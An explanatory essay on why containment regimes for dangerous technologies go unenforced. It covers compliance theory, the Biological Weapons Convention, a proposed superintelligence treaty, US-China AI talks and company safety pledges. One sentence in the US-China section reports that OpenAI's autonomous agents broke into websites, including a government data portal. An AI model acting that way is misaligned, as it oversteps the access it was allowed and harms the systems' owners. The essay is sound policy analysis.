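# Why Rules to Contain Dangerous Technologies Go Unenforced

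## What a containment regime is and the steps from proposal to enforcement

A containment regime is a set of rules, bodies and technical checks meant to limit who can build, hold or use a dangerous technology. Examples include the chemical weapons treaty and its inspectors, nuclear safeguards, and export licences for advanced computer chips. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, did much to popularise the word "containment" in debates about artificial intelligence. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he defines it as the ability to control, limit and, if need be, close down a technology at any stage of its development or deployment (reprinted in Rowe, 2025, *From the Page*). Governments use containment regimes to try to gain that ability.

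Enforcement means finding breaches of a rule and stopping or penalizing them. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Guidelines on Compliance with and Enforcement of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* define it similarly, as whatever a state does to bring violators back into compliance or to punish them through civil, administrative or criminal action.

Compliance is behaviour that matches the rule, whether or not the rule caused it. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, the legal scholar Raustiala (2000) separates it from effectiveness, by which he means the change in behaviour that a rule causes. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, governments set the total quota at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway. Compliance was nearly perfect on paper, though the Soviet Union was later found to have falsified its figures, and the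 treaties changed almost nothing. After 1991 the former Soviet states met many of their environmental obligations in full because their factories had closed. A rule can also change behaviour where compliance is poor. Los Angeles has broken federal limits on ozone pollution for decades, yet the number of days a year when it exceeded them fell from as many as 180 in the late 1980s to fewer than 60 in 1999, and Raustiala attributes part of the decline to the Clean Air Act. A high compliance rate is therefore poor evidence that a regime contains anything unless we also know what the parties would have done without it.

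### Chips, models and two laws

Rules on AI are often based on computing power, or compute, because chips and data centres are easier to count than software. Engineers measure the total computation used to train a model in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ of them per second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one H100 a little over 300 years, or 10,000 of them about twelve days. Actual runs take longer because no chip runs at full speed in practice. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

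Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, estimates that one of the most capable models may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The gap matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters of the top open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive, so a rule about large data centres does not reach the people who hold copies.

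The US controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued them in a rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They cover advanced chips, computers that contain them, and certain chipmaking equipment. Exporters need a licence to send these goods to China. The rule also restricts some end uses regardless of the product, extends to some goods made abroad with American technology, and limits the help US citizens and companies may give, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*. Its stated purpose, quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), is to restrict China's ability to buy or make high-end chips with military applications.

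The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It has separate duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to belong to a stricter class. That figure is a threshold, a measurable value above which a rule applies. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, enforces the duties on general-purpose models, and national authorities handle most of the rest. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while keeping a single European market for AI. It is only partly a containment regime, because it mostly governs how people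 may use AI rather than who may build it.

### Three different failures

A proposal to contain a technology can come to nothing in three ways, and complaints about "failed regulation" tend to run them together.

Barnett describes a regime in which states forbid any training run above a compute threshold, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the threshold obsolete. He bases it on a proposed international agreement that governments have not adopted and may never adopt. Because the ban on training is not in force, there is no evidence yet of how well governments would enforce it.

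After legislators adopt a rule, it may not start to operate, or may start years late, because the ministry has not written the regulations or no laboratory can yet run the required test. Raustiala calls this stage implementation. Europe's standards bodies, for instance, missed their first deadline for the technical standards behind the AI Act.

In the third case, the rule is in operation. Firms file forms and officials issue licences, but violators keep what they gain. For example, smugglers who move AI chips past the US controls break a rule that is already in effect and that an agency is responsible for enforcing.

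The remedy depends on which of these has happened. For example, raising fines won't help if no state has signed the treaty, and holding another summit won't help anyone find smuggled chips.

### Seven steps

A rule must pass seven steps to get from proposal to enforcement: agreement, a usable definition, approvals and technical standards, detection, a capable agency, penalties, and continued political will. Barnett's cap on training is a useful example because it would need all seven.

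An agreement to slow AI development would have to include every country with enough chips to matter, since a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. Agreements also differ in depth, which is how much they require the parties to change what they would otherwise have done. The whaling quotas required hardly any change.

An inspector must be able to apply the definition. UNEP recommends standards that are objectively quantifiable and feasible to monitor. "No training run above 10²⁵ FLOP" comes close to meeting those criteria, unlike "no dangerous AI". Someone must also update the threshold, because better training methods get more capability out of the same compute.

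Next, the policy needs clearances, which are the separate approvals required before it can proceed. Examples are a parliamentary vote or a committee's decision on how many chips make a cluster. This step also includes technical standards. For a compute cap, the hardest would probably be the standard for monitoring the chips. The monitors would have to distinguish training a model from running it day to day without exposing too much of the owner's business, and rival governments would have to believe that nobody could tamper with the monitors.

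Once a rule is in force, somebody has to detect breaches. The most demanding way to detect them is verification, which is checking by someone other than the regulated party. Barnett points out that even a government that has honestly declared all its chips must convince its rivals that it has no others, including in military data centres that it would rather not open to inspection.

An agency must then act on the results of the checks. According to UNEP, it needs the power to obtain information, enter facilities and ports, order a violation to stop, and impose sanctions. It also needs staff who can use these powers. UNEP says penalties should make breaking the law cost more than complying with it. Because no agency catches every violator, the penalties for those it does catch must exceed what they gained.

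Finally, governments have to keep wanting to contain the technology, possibly for as long as it exists. Suleyman similarly argues in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that a system able to keep improving itself would need to be contained "constantly, in perpetuity", by every laboratory and every government.

The steps do not always come in this order or take long. BIS issued its 2022 chip controls as an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a rule into effect before it has dealt with public comments, so definition and approval came at almost the same time. Some breaks are also harder to repair than others. Barnett rates a lack of deterrence and enforcement as reversible, and a government can hire inspectors or raise fines. He rates untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible. A government may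 therefore correct a lapse in enforcement easily but be unable to recover what got through during it.

### Suleyman's argument and its critics

Suleyman thinks containment has a poor historical record. In *Containment for AI*, an essay that restates the book's case, Suleyman (2024) calls it a "seemingly immutable law" that every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use, and spreads. Europe had one printing press of Gutenberg's kind in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after he invented his first in 1885, and a little over a century later there were more than two billion internal combustion engines. Inventors lose control early because other people copy and adapt their inventions. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording thoughts and helping the blind, but most buyers wanted music. Refrigerator makers did not intend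 their coolants to damage the ozone layer, though governments later contained those chemicals through the Montreal Protocol.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception, but Suleyman calls them only "a very partial and uneasy" one, because thousands of warheads are still deployed, other states want their own, and there have been accidents and near misses. He expects AI and synthetic biology to be harder to contain. In their review of his book *The Coming Wave*, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) pick out four of his reasons: the technologies serve almost any purpose, develop very fast, let a small group do outsized harm, and are becoming more autonomous.

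In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected cases against the historical claim. By his count, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological weapons. Maas suspects that the evidence is biased, because people are more likely to remember weapons that were built than technologies that never were. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, a summary of the book, lists Tokugawa Japan's resistance to foreign technology among the attempts that failed in the long run, while Maas counts the same shogunate's 250-year ban on firearms as a case of restraint. Both readings are defensible, but 250 years would surely satisfy someone who hopes to hold back a dangerous technology for a few decades.

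AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) adds civilian cases. Safety oversight made American nuclear power plants about ten times as expensive to build, and ethics boards kept researchers from deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines until several vaccines already had approval. In both cases, strong social norms supported rules that regulators could enforce. These examples show that restraint is possible even when it deprives society of large benefits. They are weaker evidence that restraint is possible when a company could make a fortune, because, as AI Impacts concedes, it is unclear how much of the forgone benefit any one company could have captured. Maas is also cautious about AI, because past restraint was easier where a technology offered no profit until the end of a long development, or where one institution controlled it, and neither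 is true of AI.

So "always" is too strong, but the pull towards spread is real, and Suleyman himself does not treat it as a reason to give up. The last part of his book proposes ten steps toward containment:

1. far more research on technical safety, on the scale of an Apollo programme
2. audits to check that safety measures work
3. choke points, such as export controls, to slow development and buy time
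4. critics who build technology themselves
5. companies that pursue a public purpose along with profit
6. governments that build technology as well as regulate it
7. treaties and alliances
8. a culture in which developers share their failures
9. popular movements that press for containment
10. coherence, so that the other nine reinforce each other

Audits relate to detection, treaties to agreement, and popular movements to political will. No separate item covers penalties, though in the 2024 essay Suleyman calls for licensing and for audits that help enforce compliance.

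Reviewers preferred the book's account of the problem to its proposed solutions. In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs call the policy proposals the book's "most provocative and problematic aspect" and find many of them naive. Their main example is the Apollo programme for safety. The moon landing was a hard engineering task with a clear endpoint, but they think an international safety programme would be more like ending poverty, which takes more than money and engineers. They also ask whether any nation or multilateral body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development worldwide, which bears on the fourth and fifth steps above. They take the proposals on governments and treaties more seriously because European and American legislators had begun to act on them.

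Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain writing in Air University's *The Coming Wave*, considers most if not all of the ten steps unattainable because of the bureaucracy and cost involved. Joshua Huminski, in Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* (2023), finds them generally sensible but expects political inertia and rivalry between states to defeat them. Both may well be right, but their judgements are general, and neither traces how a particular rule failed. Khooshabeh and Underwood object more specifically that Suleyman relies on stronger nation states, even though the technologies he describes would put power in so many hands that no state could expect to contain them alone. Containment would then have to be international, and states would have to give up some sovereignty to achieve it.

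## Why states agree to weak rules

States can choose whether to sign a treaty, and no world government can make them obey the ones they sign. Studies of international law nevertheless find that states keep most of their treaty obligations. Scholars have disagreed since the early 1990s about whether that record is encouraging, and the answer matters to anyone hoping to contain a technology by treaty.

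### Two views of compliance

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor and former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, took a hopeful view in several articles and their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They think governments seldom set out to cheat, and that most breaches happen because the treaty's wording is unclear, because a state lacks the money or officials to do what it promised, or because social and economic conditions change in ways nobody controls. They therefore favor helping states comply by settling disputes quickly, offering technical and financial aid, and making each party's conduct more visible to the others. Scholars call this the managerial school.

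States also have practical objections to punishing violators. Only major powers can impose sanctions alone, and sanctions work best against poor and weak states, so sanctions look illegitimate. Retaliation can set off counter-retaliation, and the punishing government may later need the offender's support on another issue. Some retaliation, such as overfishing in response to overfishing, also harms every party that complied.

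Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high and that states rarely punish each other, but they dispute the conclusion that punishment is therefore unnecessary. Governments choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. The paper uses the analogy of a school board that cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75% and then counts wrong notes at concerts. If there are no more than before, the rehearsals may have been useless, or the orchestra may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. In the same way, near-perfect compliance may only show that states prefer easy treaties, as the whaling states did. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have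 done without it.

### Why deeper treaties are harder to hold together

Downs and colleagues use tariffs to show why depth matters. Two states each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain even more if only the other did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Because the two states will keep trading, each can threaten to restore its high tariff for a set number of periods if the other cheats.

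Let *x* be the size of the mutual cut, *C(x)* the benefit to a state in each period when both comply, and *G(x)* the extra gain from cheating for one period while the other complies. States care a little less about the future, so the model counts each period's benefit at 95% of the one before. A punishment lasting *T* periods then deters cheating if

G(x) ≤ (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᵀ) × C(x)

The sum in brackets is 0.95 for one period of punishment, about 1.85 for two, and 19 for a punishment that never ends. In the quadratic version of the model, *G(x)* grows with the square of the cut, so doubling the cut quadruples the temptation to cheat. The benefit of complying grows at first only in proportion to the cut. As the treaty requires deeper cuts, the left side therefore catches up with the right, and only a longer punishment can still deter cheating.

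In the paper's numerical example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds only if cheating is punished for at least two periods. Under the harshest punishment, a permanent return to the old tariffs, the two states can sustain a cut of at most 37.19%. Both would like to cut further, but beyond that point a state gains by cheating even if it knows that cooperation will never resume. The 37.19% figure depends on illustrative values and is not an estimate for real trade deals. In general, deeper treaties need harsher punishments, and for some treaties no punishment of this kind is harsh enough.

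The size of the punishment matters more than its form. A court can impose it, a trade partner can act alone, or a government can hold back an unrelated deal. The cheating state must lose at least as much as it gained by cheating, which may be far more or far less than the harm to the victim.

Some treaties work without punishing violators. Once states have agreed on a procedure for emergencies at sea or for transfers between banks, a state that ignores it mostly hurts itself. Game theorists call these situations coordination games, and the managerial school is surely right about them. The dispute is about how many of the important treaties are like this. Downs and colleagues concede that they cannot settle it directly, because governments' true gains and losses are so hard to observe.

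### Evidence from arms and oil

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union reached an interim agreement on strategic arms that froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%, close to what both militaries had planned. Because these treaties were shallow, requiring little change to either side's plans, they didn't need much enforcement.

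The agreements from the end of the Cold War fit the theory less well. START, which the two governments signed in 1991, cut strategic warheads by about 40% and had no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so earlier Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaty. That is reasonable for START but less convincing for the treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles, which the two sides signed in December 1987, when few people expected the Soviet Union to disappear. The theory also risks becoming impossible to refute if its defenders reclassify as shallow every seemingly deep treaty that survives without penalties.

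Their case against innocent explanations for cheating is stronger. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 left terms such as "naval base" undefined, and Japan exploited this. But vague wording doesn't explain why the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, or why two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

Oil pollution is the most useful case because the managerial school counts it as a success. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil residue. Almost every owner installed them, although they were expensive and took up cargo space. Inspectors can see a tank far more easily than they can catch a ship discharging at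 night, which supports the managerial emphasis on visibility. But port authorities could also turn away or detain a tanker without the right certificate, and one day of detention cost its operator about $20,000, much more than the usual fine. The new rule made breaches both easier to see and more expensive, so the case partly supports each school.

In a later article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) adds that states often choose unclear wording and weak capacity. Negotiators may leave a term vague because they could not agree on it, in which case a meeting to clarify the text will fail for the same reason. A government that receives money whenever it falls short also has less reason to hurry. He also points out that the rarity of punishment is not evidence that it is ineffective, since a threat that works does not have to be carried out.

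### What the treaty data show

Downs also reports a statistical test he ran with two colleagues. It covered the fifty multilateral environmental agreements in a United Nations register that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration. Five used phrases such as "appropriate action" that were too vague to classify. Ten specified a sanction, a fine, a sanctioning procedure or enforcement in domestic courts. The researchers scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

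That is a strong association, but Downs calls the depth measure "admittedly crude". It counts how much behaviour changed between the signing and the time of the study, so a treaty gets credit for improvements it did not cause, such as the closure of Soviet factories. It is also hard to tell what causes what. States may add penalties to deep treaties because they know they will need them, or the penalties may have caused the change that the researchers scored as depth. Both explanations would support the enforcement school, but a third would not. Governments that care a lot about a problem may write strict penalties and also clean up, even if the penalties do nothing.

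*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* covers many more fields. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched about 24,000 records for studies that measured the effect of a treaty between more than two countries. They found 224, of which 82, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to pool their results in a meta-analysis. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction.

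The team also compared four features that drafters can include in treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement mechanisms. Only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make these treaties more effective, according to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary by team members Poirier and Hoffman. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that an enforcement mechanism is the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority.

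The transparency result is a problem for the managerial school, which relies heavily on transparency. Another finding is a problem for the enforcement school. Nautilus quotes Poirier as saying that trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism. The enforcement school can answer that Downsounts any harm a violator can expect as enforcement, even if the treaty doesn't mention it. A country whose partner breaks a trade promise can raise its own tariffs, but it has no equivalent response when another government mistreats its own citizens. This difference may well explain why trade and finance treaties are the exception, but Hoffman and colleagues did not test it.

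Their study has limits that matter for containment. It covers 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers tend to study treaties with good data. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the team converted them into Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error. A Z-statistic shows how clearly an effect stands out from the noise but is a poor guide to its size. Researchers also can't assign treaties to countries at random, so the states that accept sanctions may be the ones that meant to comply anyway. A security treaty may exist to prevent an event that would be rare even without it, such as a smallpox attack, so decades without one are weak evidence that the treaty works. The finding on enforcement is therefore suggestive, though its agreement with the Downs model and the tanker case is a reason to take it seriously.

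Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties negotiated in larger forums seemed to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators who need everyone's consent keep weakening the text until nobody objects.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest example of a containment treaty with a sweeping ban and almost no means of enforcing it. Governments signed it on 10 April 1972, and it came into force on 26 March 1975. Parties may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins except in types and quantities justified by peaceful or protective work, such as vaccine research. The treaty did not set up an organisation to carry out inspections. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other four permanent members each held a veto.

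The ban required little change from the United States, because President Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969, when nuclear weapons gave the country all the deterrence it wanted. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, became one of the three governments that hold its official texts, and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug and vaccine institutes. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

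Outsiders had hints of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected otherwise but had no right to send anyone to investigate. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the ban.

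Managerial explanations fit this case poorly. The line between vaccine research and weapons research can be unclear at the margin, but filling missiles with smallpox cannot result from misreading a treaty, and scientists who could do it had the capacity to comply. The Downs model fits better. The Soviet military got a weapon that it believed its rival had given up, the risk of discovery was low, and discovery carried no set penalty. Mistrust made things worse. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about having stopped.

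After the Cold War, governments tried to add verification to the treaty. A group of experts studied possible measures in 1992 and 1993, and formal negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits to them, and set up an organisation to investigate suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes could not save it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, since a weapons laboratory looks much like any other, and that visits would expose commercial secrets and defensive research. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, the American refusal ended the attempt.

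The American objection had some merit, since a few visits a year might well have missed a programme like Biopreparat. But the alternative turned out to be no inspections for biological weapons at all. The chemical weapons treaty of 1993 at least created an inspectorate, although Syria managed to deceive it.

In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to reconsider verification, and in September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with the help of AI. The treaty still has no inspectors in 2026. A 2026 law paper, *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, examines a much smaller step, which is to require companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers' orders. It argues that the Convention and a Security Council resolution already provide the legal basis, so governments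 would only have to clarify what they have agreed to. But it predicts that consensus on any new or expanded obligation will be difficult to reach.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Proposals for an AI treaty go much deeper than any of this. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards AI that is far more capable than people at every mental task. They believe that such a system, built with anything like current methods, could kill everyone. Their draft fills in the kind of regime that Barnett describes, which caps training and tracks new chips. It would require states to:

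- forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴
- find existing AI chips and put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility
- stop research that would make general AI systems more capable or make the treaty harder to verify
- deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement
- respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and then with whatever else it takes to disrupt the work

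The limit of 16 H100s makes sense because, running at full speed, they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes a secret run in a small unmonitored cluster slow and unattractive. The same cluster could pass the lower threshold in about a week, so the limit is much better at stopping forbidden runs than at making people ask permission for runs between the two thresholds. The ban on research is there because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, ordinary computers could eventually do the work of a monitored data centre.

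This treaty would be extraordinarily deep by Downs and colleagues' measure. Models already released in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, took more computation to train than the draft would allow. The two leading AI powers would have to stop, possibly for decades, the work their largest companies are spending most of their money on. The United States would also give up its lead, as the authors acknowledge.

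The temptation to cheat would be correspondingly large. In the tariff model, a state that cheats gains for a year and then loses in later years. A state that secretly built superintelligence and managed to control it might become too powerful for anyone to punish. The prospect of future losses, which holds the tariff treaty together, would then not deter it, so enforcement would have to work before the state finished building it. This is why the draft puts so much weight on finding chips early and treats a single violation as intolerable, whereas the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived several new nuclear states.

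If a treaty only monitored the chips that governments volunteered, Scher and colleagues expect that China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some. Because existing data centres would keep running under supervision, a government that left the treaty could resume training quickly. An honest government might therefore leave for fear that the other was about to. Governments also limit what they will sign because they worry about what inspectors might learn. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to model weights and training processes. It also argues that the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty when it could regulate at home.

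If leaders in both capitals were convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, they would gain nothing by cheating. The prisoner's dilemma would become something close to a coordination game, and the treaty would need far less punishment to hold. Scher and colleagues make a version of this argument when they say that political will would follow if leaders understood the danger. But the argument weakens quickly if leaders have doubts. A leader who put the risk of extinction at 10% and the chance of permanent military dominance somewhat higher would still have a motive to cheat, and even more reason to suspect that the rival was cheating. Scher and colleagues think a 10% risk should be enough to get governments to negotiate. It may be, but it would not keep them from cheating on the agreement they reached. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that as of mid-2025 neither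 government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### Where talks between Washington and Beijing stand

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, which probably required neither country to change anything. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold a new round of safety talks. Former US officials told Chow that Washington would benefit from learning about China's progress and weaknesses, which would give it a reason to talk even if no agreement followed.

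At their next summit, in Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Such a channel is needed. OpenAI had recently acknowledged that its autonomous agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would want to know quickly whether it was under attack.

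In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded less sure, telling reporters on 10 November that officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. Trump and Xi were due to discuss the hotline again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The basic terms were still unsettled shortly before they met. In the Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would answer the hotline at each end.

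A hotline is about as shallow as an agreement can be. Downs lists procedures for reporting nuclear accidents among his examples of coordination games, and an AI incident channel belongs in the same group. Neither side gains by ignoring it, so it needs no inspectors or penalties, which largely explains why the two governments could agree on it. Neither has agreed to forgo any training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted in The Straits Times, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

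Shallow agreements can lead to deeper ones. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline on 20 June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than seven weeks later. Scher and colleagues hope AI agreements can develop in a similar way, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building before any limits on training. But the parties to the biological weapons treaty still have not added inspectors after more than fifty years. Chatham House suspects that serious rules for AI will come only after a crisis has made inaction worse for states than cooperation. That could be too late, because AI might do irreversible harm the first time it fails.

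## Why voluntary promises by companies give way

No treaty governs the most advanced AI, and the companies that make it chose many of the limits on it themselves. Since 2023 they have promised governments and the public that they will test models before release, guard them against theft, and stop if they cannot make them safe. They have kept some of these promises and ignored others, and at least one company rewrote its central promise before it became hard to keep.

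### The companies' dilemma

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to release a model. Each can take care, by spending extra months on testing and safeguards, or rush. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies would rather take care and get 3 each than rush and get 2 each. But if B takes care, A can get 4 by rushing, because it wins customers and investors while B is still testing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing too and only 1 by taking care. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both rush and get 2 each. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the tariff example. A promise to take care changes none of these numbers, so on its own it gives neither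 company a reason to keep it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes a similar argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026): if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The argument is plausible, but it also justifies Anthropic's own decision to keep developing AI.

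The result can change if the companies release many models. Suppose A takes care until it sees B rush, then rushes in every later round. By rushing, B gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so it will hold back if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If B could rush for two rounds before A noticed, it would have to value the next round at least about 71% as much as the present one. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when companies can see what their rivals are doing. As with a treaty on superintelligence, the threat of retaliation fails if a company expects its next model to settle the race. Like retaliatory overfishing, dropping safeguards to punish one rival also hurts the companies that kept their promises.

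An outside enforcer is a more direct solution. If rushing reliably brought a penalty of more than 1, taking care would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the companies would not need to trust each other. Courts and customers can have some of the same effect if an unsafe release costs a company enough.

### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

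- have testers attack their models to look for dangerous abilities
- share information about risks
- protect model weights, the trained parameters, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research the risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

The White House attached no penalties and set up no way to check.

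In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They answered the questions for all 16 companies using what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

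The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Anthropic second with 80%, while Apple, the last to sign, got 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but half the companies passed automatically because they make no audio or image models.

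A zero in this study means the team found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, though the company may still have kept it. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and several signatories hardly develop models. In other respects, the scoring was generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

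The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to what the White House wanted. If so, the commitments were easier for the first group to meet, and its high scores could reflect what those companies were already doing.

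The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, had stricter terms. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, to explain what they would do on reaching one, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back below the threshold. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks describing these thresholds and plans. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework by November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories.

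In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks published by twelve companies against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The bigger problem for enforcement is that many of the commitments are too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them.

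### Clauses that look at the competition

Most of these frameworks consist of if-then promises. If a model reaches a certain ability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

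Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model of similarly dangerous ability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These are real restrictions, but the condition about overall risk may become easier to meet just when it matters, because a second poorly protected model on the market adds less danger than the first.

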